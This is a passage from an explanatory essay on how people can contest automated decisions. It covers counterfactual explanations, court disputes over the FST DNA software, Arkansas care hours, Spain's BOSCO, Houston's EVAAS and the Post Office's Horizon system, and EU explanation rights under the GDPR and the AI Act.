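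This means that a person with new evidence has to show what it changes, though the case for listening to them is no weaker. The lender usually has no model that includes the new fact, so the applicant and the lender end up negotiating, as Freiesleben and colleagues say. Applicants will also submit only evidence in their favour, whereas the theorem assumes that the lender sees the new fact for everyone.

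None of the three kinds quite fits Ana's case, because the fault is in her program's rule, not in her data or a prediction.

### Which what-if answer would have helped?

Huang and Grote start with several ways a decision can go wrong and ask whether a counterfactual would expose each one. Unlike Freiesleben and colleagues, they include discrimination.

Kyle Behm, the applicant with bipolar disorder who scored "red" on a personality test, needed the counterfactual that he would have got an interview with a better result. If that were false, he could hardly blame the test. An employer could instead have told him, perhaps truthfully, that he would have got the job with a PhD, which would have been no use to him.

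Yaojun would have been lucky to receive a counterfactual about his diet. The hospital could automatically choose the most useful counterfactual for him only if it knew where its model goes wrong, and in that case it could have corrected the model.

Counterfactuals can sometimes reveal discrimination directly. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, using data known to produce bias against Black students. They then looked for changes to five students' data that would have given each student an average prediction. All five needed a different exam score, but the two Black students' race also had to be changed to white.

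However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged isn't evidence that race was irrelevant. An employer that wanted to rule out discrimination would have to test every combination of forbidden characteristics. Huang and Grote imagine a model that rejects a woman who isn't white. The model might still reject her if she were white, or if she were a man, but accept a white man with the same record. Testing race and sex separately would miss this.

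Each of k yes-or-no characteristics can change or stay the same, which gives 2^k combinations. One combination changes nothing, which leaves 2^k − 1 counterfactuals to check. There are 3 for two characteristics, 7 for three and 1,023 for ten.

Huang and Grote regard this growth as a serious problem. For ten characteristics, though, the calculation is manageable, because a computer can run most lending models 1,023 times very quickly and show the applicant only the combinations that change the decision. But even a complete check would find only direct effects. If the model uses postcodes that correlate closely with race, changing the recorded race but not the postcode may not change the decision.

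### Who chooses the explanation?

Freiesleben and colleagues mostly assume that the lender wants to correct its mistakes, since it loses money by refusing good customers. They leave open what happens when the lender's and applicant's interests conflict. Huang and Grote consider that conflict the main problem with counterfactuals. Kenji would have been hired if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. An employer that had to give him only one true explanation would prefer the first. Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call this kind of selection "explanation hacking".

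Requiring the employer to always report the smallest change wouldn't prevent this, because somebody has to define "smallest". When Wachter and colleagues measured distance without adjusting for how much each input normally varies, their method gave one student a target grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. With the adjustment described above, it changed only the student's exam score. An employer that chose how to measure distance could make a change in experience look smaller than a change in race without stating anything false.

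Sullivan and Kasirzadeh propose giving people the explanation that best helps them understand why the decision was made. Huang and Grote object that such an explanation could still leave out Kenji's race if race wasn't the main reason.

They propose letting each person run the model a limited number of times with inputs of their choice. Behm could check whether a different test result would change the decision, and Kenji could do the same with his race. People know things about themselves that the decision-maker doesn't, and if they choose the inputs, the decision-maker can't steer them away from an awkward answer.

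People may still not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare such a person to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows their own life but not which part of it is relevant. They suggest that summaries of the inputs a model generally relies on could help, and that caseworkers who know the model, the law and earlier disputes could suggest questions. A person with five questions could start with the most likely explanation or spread the questions over different kinds of facts.

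If the model rejects Kenji and accepts the same application from a white man, he has evidence about his own case, however erratic the model is elsewhere. He doesn't need to know how it treats other people. Five answers about an arbitrarily complex model wouldn't reveal that, since Günther and colleagues extend their result to any finite number of explanations.

### What the questions would cost

People who learn which inputs matter can change them without becoming better borrowers or employees. Huang and Grote warn that privileged people find this easier, so it could increase inequality over time. Caseworkers also cost money. With enough answers, someone could rebuild a company's model or infer sensitive facts about the people in its data. Methods for protecting privacy work only if the number of questions is limited, and every limit makes a wronged person less likely to find the evidence.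 Even a limit of five questions per person may not be enough, since 10,000 applicants could pool 50,000 answers.

These risks depend on the kind of question. Kenji can't change his race to get a job, so telling him what difference it made gives him little opportunity to cheat. Someone who asks for a new result with a corrected debt figure, and has the bank statement to prove it, isn't cheating. The risk is greatest when people can freely try out inputs that are easy to fake, such as hobbies on a job application. A lender could answer the first two kinds of question generously and limit the third. Postcodes are harder to classify because they may stand in for race, but an applicant could also fake one by using a friend's address.

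A lender that used a short points table, as Rudin recommends, would need none of this, since applicants could work out the answers themselves. The benefits office has even less reason to limit questions, because its criteria are already public and its program contains no data about other families that an answer could reveal. It could put the program online and let people try it as often as they liked.

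## What has come out when people in a dispute got to read the code?

Few institutions let people try out their programs freely. In the five disputes described here, people had to fight, usually in court, to see anything of the program. People found several of the worst errors without reading the code, but one would probably have stayed hidden if no one had read it.

### A DNA program that dropped data

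New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) in 2010 for samples that contain several people's DNA. The program calculated how strongly a sample supported the claim that a suspect's DNA was in it. According to ProPublica, the office used FST in about 1,350 criminal cases between 2011 and 2017, when it phased the program out.

Defence lawyers wanted their own experts to examine the program. For more than five years the office successfully opposed this in court, even when the experts would have had to keep the code confidential. In July 2016 Valerie Caproni, a federal judge, became the first to order the lab to hand the code over. ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* reports that she held the code relevant at least to a pretrial hearing on whether the DNA evidence was admissible. Her order barred everyone in the case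 from sharing or discussing the code.

The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, found a function that discarded data under certain circumstances. Nobody outside the lab had known about it. According to *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System*, the function conflicted with the method the lab had described in testimony, peer-reviewed publications and at conferences.

Programs of this kind look at several locations in the DNA. At each one they calculate how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if a stranger did. They then multiply the results. Suppose three locations give 10, 20 and 0.05. The product is 10, which is fairly weak evidence against the suspect. If the program drops the third location, the product is 200. The jury would hear 200 and could not tell from it that the program had dropped the only location in the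 suspect's favour.

Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, measured the function's effect on 439 samples from the lab's validation study. It dropped data in 104 of them, or 23.7%, and skewed results towards including people whose DNA wasn't there. A shift in the number may be too small to matter to a jury, so this doesn't mean a quarter of the criminal cases were wrong. But the validation study no longer described the program the courts were relying on. Adams, Lorenz and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)*, traced the problem to seemingly minor changes that the lab made after validation.

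Adams found the function despite Caproni's confidentiality order, which suggests that courts can often protect a secret and still let an expert examine it. But the order prevented him from telling the lawyers in more than a thousand other cases. In 2017 ProPublica asked Caproni to lift the order, and she did. ProPublica then published the code so that anyone whose case had involved FST could have the result checked, as it reported in *Federal judge unseals New York crime lab's software for analyzing DNA evidence*.

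### Care hours in Arkansas

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled and frail elderly people would get under Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. Nurses had previously made that decision. The algorithm cut the hours of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, from the maximum of 56 a week to 32. In one lawsuit, recipients said the change had reduced their hours by 43% on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

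Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, tried to find out why his clients' hours of care had been cut. The journalist Colin Lecher describes the case in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, republished by the University of Michigan IHPI. The nurses who visited the clients told them that the computer had decided. After Legal Aid sued and could demand information, its lawyers learned that only about 60 of the many questions in the assessment counted. The program scored the answers and sorted people into categories, each with its own number of hours.

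Lecher describes several different kinds of faults that came out. An assessor had recorded that an amputee had no foot problems, so the program received a misleading input. The method itself was so sensitive that scoring three instead of four on a handful of questions could reduce some people's hours by dozens a month. The company that supplied the software had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. It had also installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes problems.

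A lawyer with a client's assessment and a description of the official method could in principle have caught the mistake about cerebral palsy by working out the client's category by hand. The lawyer could also have seen the sharp drop between three and four in that description. Neither check requires source code, but both require a complete description, and recipients had nothing like that when their hours were cut.

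The state defended the algorithm as "much more objective" than the nurses and said that many people's hours had gone up. Recipients answered that the state couldn't produce data on the increases or the decreases. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports a federal official writing that Arkansas couldn't let nurses allocate hours at their discretion, which gave the state a reason not to return to the old system.

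In May 2018 a state judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the department from using the algorithm because it hadn't given the public adequate notice before adopting it, the Associated Press (2018) reported. The ruling wasn't based on how the algorithm handled cerebral palsy or diabetes. The department then passed an emergency rule and went on using the algorithm. Griffen held the department in contempt, but the state's supreme court overturned that finding five to two, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

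So the recipients won on a ground that required no knowledge of the program, and they gained only a pause. Their testimony may have achieved more. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care* reports that legislators allowed the rules to proceed, but the subcommittee chairman told the recipients this was "not the system we want".

### Spain's electricity discount

The Spanish program BOSCO is the closest real counterpart to the one that refused Ana. It decides whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills by checking whether they meet the regulations' definition of a "vulnerable" or "severely vulnerable" consumer. The criteria are public, and the program is only supposed to apply them.

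In 2018 Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, asked the responsible ministry for BOSCO's technical documentation and code. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release the specification and the results of its tests, but not the code. Those documents were enough for Civio to report in 2019 that the program was refusing people entitled to the discount, including some widowed pensioners and large families.

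Civio spent the next six years in court trying to get the code as well. The government cited intellectual property and security. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) calls the intellectual property argument an excuse. Civio lost twice before the Supreme Court took the case. In September 2025, the court ruled in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025) that the ministry should provide the code. It treated access to public information as a constitutional right that people can exercise against public authorities, not merely as a principle to guide those authorities.

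OBSERVACOM's *Spanish Supreme Court recognizes the right to access the source code* summarises the ruling as meaning that the state can't use intellectual property to prevent public scrutiny. That is a little too sweeping, because the court weighed the competing interests in this case and could weigh them differently for, say, a program that selects tax returns for inspection.

The objections to disclosure are unusually weak for BOSCO. The ministry doesn't sell the program, so a rival could hardly hurt it by copying the code. Attackers might look for a way into the database, which is a good reason to remove passwords and connection details and fix any security holes before publication, but not to hide the lines that compare someone's income with a limit. Those lines wouldn't help anyone cheat either, because the criteria are already public, as they are for Ana's benefit.

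Civio had found wrongful refusals before it won the right to read any code. Reading the code can show what caused each one, and may reveal mistakes that neither the ministry's tests nor refused applicants' complaints had uncovered.

### Teachers' scores in Houston

Starting in 2012, Houston's school district rated its teachers partly with EVAAS, a commercial program that uses test results to estimate how much each teacher contributed to students' progress. According to Courthouse News, the district soon announced a goal of dismissing 85% of the teachers it rated as ineffective. The teachers' union sued.

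SAS, the company that makes EVAAS, treated the algorithms as trade secrets and wouldn't share them with the teachers or even with their employer, the district. The district was therefore using scores it couldn't check itself. Teachers received reports and general explanations of the method. During the lawsuit, their expert saw much more of the code than a teacher could, but still couldn't reproduce the scores.

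The teachers in this case complained that they had no way to find out whether their scores were wrong, and nobody proved that any particular score was. Judge Stephen Smith agreed in the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) that having no way to find out could violate their constitutional right to a fair procedure. He pointed out that a score could be wrong for many reasons, from data-entry mistakes to glitches in the code. The district had also told teachers that it wouldn't recalculate one teacher's score, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everybody else's score.

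According to Midpage, the district argued that EVAAS was only one factor in a dismissal hearing and that SAS didn't have to reveal its secrets. Smith rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims but let the claim about fair procedure go to trial. He wrote that if a public agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with a fair procedure, the remedy is to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact". The parties settled in October 2017, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers couldn't verify.

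This seems a good answer to trade secrecy, at least where a public body makes the decision. SAS could keep its method secret, but the district could not dismiss teachers without evidence that they could examine. It would help a borrower less if the lender has no constitutional duties, and European courts deal with that conflict under data-protection law. It also did not settle whether the scores were any good.

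### Horizon and the computer that is always right

From 1999 the British Post Office used Horizon, a system built by Fujitsu, to keep the accounts of its branches. When Horizon recorded more money than was in the till, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. It also prosecuted many subpostmasters. According to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from a system that turned out to be faulty.

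Individual defendants asked for information about Horizon and got little. Later, 555 claimants sued the Post Office together. Their most important evidence was Fujitsu's records, especially a log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted disclosing. In December 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter those accounts remotely. Computer Weekly credits his rulings with making the later compensation possible.

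One of the faults shows how little code a person may need to read to see that something is wrong. In 2015 a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, was moving £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch. Her screen didn't respond properly, so she pressed the key several times. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, and the accounts now showed her holding £24,000 that had never existed. A list of the transactions makes the mistake obvious to anyone who knows there was only one bag of cash. Investigators needed Fujitsu's records to explain why it happened and to find out which other branches it had affected.

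A change in English law made computer evidence harder to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on such evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1995 the Post Office told the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, that it found this rule "somewhat onerous", as Computer Weekly later revealed. The commission recommended repealing the rule, and Parliament did. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) paraphrased this as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show that it isn't.

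Subpostmasters could hardly show that the Horizon software was faulty, because the evidence was in Fujitsu's error log. Cen and colleagues found the same "Catch-22" in lawsuits about AI.

It is less certain how many convictions the presumption caused. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says its author, who has followed the affair for years, knows of no case against a subpostmaster in which anyone quoted it. The presumption may still have influenced what lawyers thought worth asking for. But even without it, courts might have convicted many of the same people if they had never ordered disclosure of the error log.

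Attempts at reform have so far achieved little. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing back the old rule. The government had already objected in 2024 that almost every criminal case now involves some computer evidence, so a new burden of proof would impede prosecutors. Her second version, in March, partly met that objection. It would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). In other cases the court would have had to be "reasonably satisfied" that the evidence was reliable.

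That seems workable, since nobody would have to prove that the clock on a parking ticket machine was right unless a motorist had a reason to doubt it. The minister had also written to Lord Arbuthnot that France, Germany and India all require more proof that digital evidence is reliable, and Arbuthnot remarked that their criminal courts had not ground to a halt.

However, he had the impression that the minister wanted to deal with the problem through the rules of court procedure. Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment, and the bill became law in May without it. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, met in June, and its *Minutes* (2026) contain no item on computer evidence. They do record the committee's view that procedural rules can't determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption about computers is also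 common law, so the committee may find that it can change what the parties must disclose but not the presumption itself.

Disclosure may matter more than abolishing the presumption. In the March debate, Baroness Kidron asked how a person harmed by a glitch could make their case "without having proper access to the system" that produced the evidence, and abolition wouldn't give them that access.

### The case against asking for source code

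*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and six colleagues, argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for holding a decision-maker to account.

Some critics of code disclosure doubt that it is sufficient, because even experts can't always predict from the code what a large program will do, and because a learned model's rule is in its fitted numbers rather than its code. A reader also can't tell whether the published code is the code that made the decision. These critics doubt that disclosure is necessary, because an authority can use cryptography to prove particular facts about a decision while keeping the program secret. They also think full disclosure is sometimes harmful. For example, if a tax agency published how it chooses whom to audit, tax cheats would know what to avoid.

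What they propose instead is that authorities prove "procedural regularity", which means that the authority fixed its rule before it saw the cases and applied that rule to everyone. In simplified form, a benefits office would do this as follows:

1. Before it decides any applications, the office publishes a short fingerprint of its program, c = H(p, r). Here p is the program, r is a long random number, and H is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to carry out and practically impossible to reverse. Nobody can work out the program from c, and the office can't later find a different program that has the same fingerprint.
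2. For each application, it publishes similar fingerprints of the applicant's data and the result.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof. This is a piece of mathematics that convinces anyone who checks it that the fingerprinted program, run on the fingerprinted data, gives the fingerprinted result. It reveals nothing else about the program or the data.
4. If there is a dispute, a court can order the office to reveal p and r. The court recalculates the fingerprint, confirms that this is the program the office committed itself to, and examines the rule.

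With the first three steps, an applicant could check that the office had used her correct data and hadn't invented a special rule for her. She wouldn't need to trust the office or understand the program.

But the first three steps would not help Ana, because the office would send her a valid proof that version 4.2 refuses a household like hers. Kroll and colleagues allow for this, since a court or other overseer can inspect the rule, and designers can prove further properties if someone has specified them.

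### What it took to find each error

The five disputes mostly support Kroll and colleagues' criticism of source code. Their remedy does less well:

| Problem | What could reveal it | Would a proof of regularity have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| FST dropped DNA data | The code, and an expert to read it | Partly: the fingerprint would have changed after validation |
| Arkansas's software miscoded cerebral palsy | The official method, and one client's assessment | Only if the state had committed itself to the official method |
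| An amputee had "no foot problems" | The client's own file | No |
| BOSCO refused people who qualified | The specification, the test results and the regulations | No |
| Houston's teachers couldn't check their scores | The method, the whole district's data and an expert | Yes, for the calculation |
| Horizon repeated a transfer | The list of transactions, then the error log | No |
| Fujitsu could alter branch accounts | Access records and witnesses | Yes, if each day's accounts had a fingerprint |

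FST is the only case here in which someone clearly had to read the code. A specification would have misled Adams, because the lab's published description of its method was false. Outside testers might have caught the error without the code by writing their own program from that description and running both programs on the same samples. But they would have needed a working copy of FST, and a lab that refused to show its code even in confidence would probably have refused that too. Even with a copy, they would have learned only that the two programs disagreed, not why.

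The substitutes for code, such as specifications, test reports and descriptions in court, usually come from the institution whose decision is in dispute. People can do without the code if these are honest and complete, but otherwise the code may be the only record of what the program did.

Cryptographic proofs suit the Houston case best. SAS could have proved that a teacher's score came from the method it had committed to, without showing the method to anyone. The teacher would then have known that nobody had tampered with her score, but not whether the method was a fair way to judge teachers or whether the district had assigned the right students to her. Such proofs also take far more computing than the calculation itself, which is an obstacle for a statistical analysis of a whole school district.

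Their expert's experience suggests that reading the code alone would hardly have helped the teachers either. No one can recalculate a score from the program and one teacher's file if the score depends on thousands of other people's results. Expert help was also scarce in the other disputes. The FST defendants needed someone who understood both programming and DNA statistics, and most of the people convicted before 2016 had no such person with access to the code.

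A fingerprint also has to exist before the dispute begins. Nobody made one for Horizon, or for Capture, the accounting program that some Post Office branches used before it. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords in March 2026 that when he first raised the Capture cases, the Post Office had no information about the system. Campaigners and former subpostmasters had to piece together how the program, which ran from floppy disks, had worked. When he spoke, the first of their appeals had only just reached the Court of Appeal.

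## What must an explanation contain by law?

Most of the people in those disputes had to sue to learn how a program had treated them. In the European Union, a refused applicant can ask the organisation first. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers almost every organisation that processes data about people by computer. It does not distinguish between rule programs and learned models, so it covers both Ana's benefits office and Lena's lender.

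Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly agreed to it. Article 15(1)(h) lets people who face such a decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

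A lender that relies on the contract or the applicant's consent must let her give her point of view, contest the decision and have a person intervene. A benefits office would rely on the exception for decisions that a law authorises, and that law must then provide the safeguards. Ana's right to object by 30 June therefore comes from her country's law, not directly from Article 22.

### Is there a right to an explanation?

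Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't mention explanations. The regulation mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision reached" only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble. Courts use recitals to interpret a regulation, but recitals aren't binding. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi therefore argued in 2017 that the GDPR gives people no right to have a particular decision explained.

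They also pointed out that the phrase "meaningful information" appears in Articles 13 and 14, which cover what organisations must tell people when obtaining their data. There is usually no decision to explain at that point, so the phrase seemed to them to mean a general description of the system. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if people can use it, at least to exercise their other rights under the GDPR.

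The difference would matter to Ana because, on the narrow reading, her office could have answered, "Our program adds up the household's income and compares it with the legal limit." That answer is true of both the faulty program and a correct one.

### A score can be a decision

According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had the chance to interpret Article 22 in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The court's interpretations of EU law bind national courts. In this case, a lender had rejected a loan applicant after receiving a poor credit report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA said it only calculated scores, and that any harm came from the lender's independent decision.

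The court rejected this argument. According to the National Law Review, the court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to agree to a contract. Otherwise an applicant might not get an explanation from anyone, because the lender doesn't know how the agency calculated the score and the agency would say it hadn't decided anything. The same reasoning makes it hard for a benefits office to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk sign whatever the program produces.

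The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that applies even if nobody invokes it, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*. The court left it to a German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception for SCHUFA.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. A lender could then rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal kept the right to contest. The AI rules in the same package became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amends the AI Act and two regulations on aviation and machinery but not the GDPR.

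### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian phone company refused a customer, CK, a ten-euro-a-month contract on the grounds that she had poor credit, relying on an automated assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked why, the agency sent her a score that indicated very good credit, and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency owed CK a better explanation, or at least better reasons for not giving one. The city of Vienna was supposed to enforce the ruling, but decided that the agency had done enough, although it had told her nothing more. CK went to court again. This time the court appointed an expert, who thought she should receive:

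- the data about her that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the formula gave to each of her data
- the ranges within which different data received the same value
- a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest

The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required all this. The CJEU answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). It began by comparing translations of "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions of the GDPR use words for "useful", the Romanian version "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish versions "important". The English and German words can mean both that people can understand the information and that it has some value. The CJEU decided that these meanings complement each other.

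The court held that Article 15(1)(h) contains "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result, because people can't contest a decision effectively if they don't understand the reasons for it. That settled the main question in the 2017 dispute, largely in favour of Selbst and Powles.

An organisation must explain, concisely and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The court held that an algorithm or other complex formula, or a detailed description of every step, doesn't meet this requirement because neither is concise and intelligible enough. This fits the code-reading experiments, in which even programmers often failed to understand short methods. But an organisation can't use the complexity of its system as a reason to refuse to explain a decision.

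The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed her result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which may leave out the one fact that would have revealed a mistake. The judges said only that the Austrian court "could" find such information sufficient in a case like CK's, so a lender that sends every applicant one counterfactual can't be sure that it has complied.

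The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), is slightly more generous to applicants than one passage of the judgment. The release says the organisation must explain which data it used "and how they have been used", while the passage mentions only which data were used. The press release isn't binding, but the difference probably doesn't matter, since an organisation can hardly explain the procedure it applied without describing how it used the data.

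### Who decides what is secret?

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it didn't have to tell CK more because its method was a trade secret. Austrian law supported that argument, since people generally had no right of access if access would endanger a business secret.

The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a general exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the applicant may see.

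This division of labour is sensible because a company has an interest in finding that its own method is secret. It resembles the New York DNA case, in which an expert examined the code in confidence, but under the GDPR the applicant may never have to argue over the code. The weakness is that someone at the authority must be able to understand the material, and the Austrian court needed an outside expert to work out what CK should be told.

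The judgment also leaves an applicant dependent on an authority or court if she suspects that an explanation is false. The Austrian court had worried about this because the score CK received didn't match the refusal. The CJEU answered that CK was entitled to see the credit profile the phone company had used, and to an explanation of why it differed from her score. It didn't give her a general right to see the other customers' scores that the expert wanted her to have to check the explanation. An authority or court can examine such data itself and decide whether to show her any of it.

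### What would Ana's office have to tell her?

Assume that the program refused Ana without any real human involvement. If she asks for an explanation, her office might consider sending either of these answers:

> We used your household's income and the number of your children. With 51 euros less income, you would have qualified.

> We added up the income of everyone in your household, including your son's 150 euros, and compared the total of 1,850 euros with your limit of 1,800 euros.

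The shorter answer identifies the data and describes how a different income would have changed the result. An office could argue that this is what the court suggested, although the answer leaves out how the program arrived at the income. The longer answer is still only one sentence, but it describes the procedure the program actually applied, so anyone who knew Article 2 could see the mistake.

The word "actually" helps Ana. An explanation copied from the benefits law would be wrong, because it would describe the procedure the program should have applied, not the one it did apply. But the judgment doesn't require the office to send her Article 2. Górski wants a justification that connects the facts to the relevant legal provisions, which would go further than the judgment requires.

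Ana also has a separate right under Article 15 to a copy of her data. This right includes results an organisation has produced about a person, such as CK's credit profile, so it should cover the total of 1,850 euros. Lena would benefit more, because her copy would show the debt she had already repaid, and the GDPR gives her a right to have the record corrected.

An organisation normally has a month to answer such requests and can take two more if they are complex, so the answer may come after the deadline for objecting. If Ana asked on 1 June, the office could lawfully answer on 1 July, a day after her deadline. She would do better to object at once and add her reasons later, if the procedure lets her.

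### Stronger rights for borrowers

Under Article 18(8) of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, a lender that uses automated processing to assess a consumer's creditworthiness must, on request, clearly explain the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give her point of view and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. If the lender rejects her application, it must tell her that it used automated processing and how to contest the result.

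This right applies whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing, so a lender can't avoid it by showing that an employee made the final decision. Lena could use the review to prove that she had paid off the loan. Aisha, whose bank refused her a mortgage, would have to rely on other rules because the directive doesn't cover mortgages.

The directive required member states to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. As with any directive, the rules take effect for borrowers through national laws. If a country is late in passing those laws, a borrower generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private lender. Ana can't use the directive because her case is about a benefit, not a loan.

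### Does Article 86 of the AI Act apply yet?

The AI Act has its own right to an explanation, set out in *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk). It covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system and that seriously affect someone in a way the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, with one category excepted. The list includes systems that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits.

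Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a human plays a real part. This is its main advantage, because it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The European consumer organisation BEUC concludes in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 does not apply if a person can get the explanation under the GDPR.

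Article 86 formally applies already, but it is hard to say whether anyone can use it today. Under Article 113, the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, apart from listed exceptions. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of the rules on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and no exception mentions it. The law firm Steptoe confirms that obligations the amendments don't specifically address keep their original dates.

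The rules that classify a system as high-risk are in section 1 of Chapter III, which is one of the postponed parts. A lender could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 covers none before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list identifies those systems without the postponed rules.

Article 111(2) is a bigger problem. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the postponed rules apply, "this Regulation" binds its operators, including the organisations that use it, only if its design changes significantly after that date. Every Annex III system in use today predates the December 2027 start date, so on a literal reading Article 86 doesn't yet bind any of the organisations using them. A lender that never redesigned its model might never have to comply, while public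 authorities would have until 2 August 2030.

The recital that explains this exemption suggests a narrower purpose, which is to give providers more time and spare them new certification for an unchanged design. That has little to do with whether a bank can explain a refusal. Legislators also kept the original date for Article 86 when they postponed the other rules. These are reasonable arguments for a narrow exemption, but its text refers to "this Regulation", which, read literally, includes Article 86. Until a court decides, a refused applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

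Ana wouldn't benefit even if every doubt were resolved in applicants' favour, because the Commission doesn't classify a program as AI if it only follows fixed rules written by people. If a learned model had made the same mistake, Article 86 might have got her an answer such as "the system found your household's income too high, and this was the main reason for the refusal". That covers the role of the system and the main element of the decision, but doesn't reveal whose income the system counted. BEUC wants guidelines that require explanations to let people identify possible breaches of their rights, and require organisations to send explanations without being asked.

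### Uber's drivers

Regulators sometimes enforce Article 22. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for automatically blocking drivers' accounts. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator, explains that Uber had blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. No human took part in these decisions, and blocked drivers couldn't earn money through Uber.

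The case covered events between 2018 and 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (October 2026). The Dutch authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about its automated decisions. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed against the fine.

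The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, submitted the drivers' complaint in 2020, and the decision came about six years later. A fine this large gives other companies a strong reason to involve people in decisions such as suspensions. But an individual driver can't tell from the fine whether the suspicion of fraud against him was justified, and a driver wrongly suspended in 2019 needed to know that at the time.

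### France: the calculation with the person's own figures

French public authorities have more detailed duties. If an authority bases a decision about someone on an algorithm, even partly, it must state this in the decision. On request, it must then explain in an intelligible form:

- how far and in what way the algorithm contributed to the decision
- which data it processed and where they came from
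- the parameters and, where appropriate, their weights, as applied to the person's situation
- the operations that the algorithm carried out

All but the smallest authorities must also publish the rules of the main algorithms they use for individual decisions.

These duties would help Ana. Her office would have to tell her that the program had added her son's 150 euros to her 1,700, because the addition is one of the operations it carried out. French law also requires an authority to give written reasons, in law and in fact, when it refuses a benefit to which everyone who meets the conditions is entitled. If she filed an administrative appeal, the authority couldn't let a program alone decide it.

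A fully automated decision would be void if the authority didn't mention the algorithm in it. Ana could then win without finding the mistake, though the office might refuse her again with the right notice attached.

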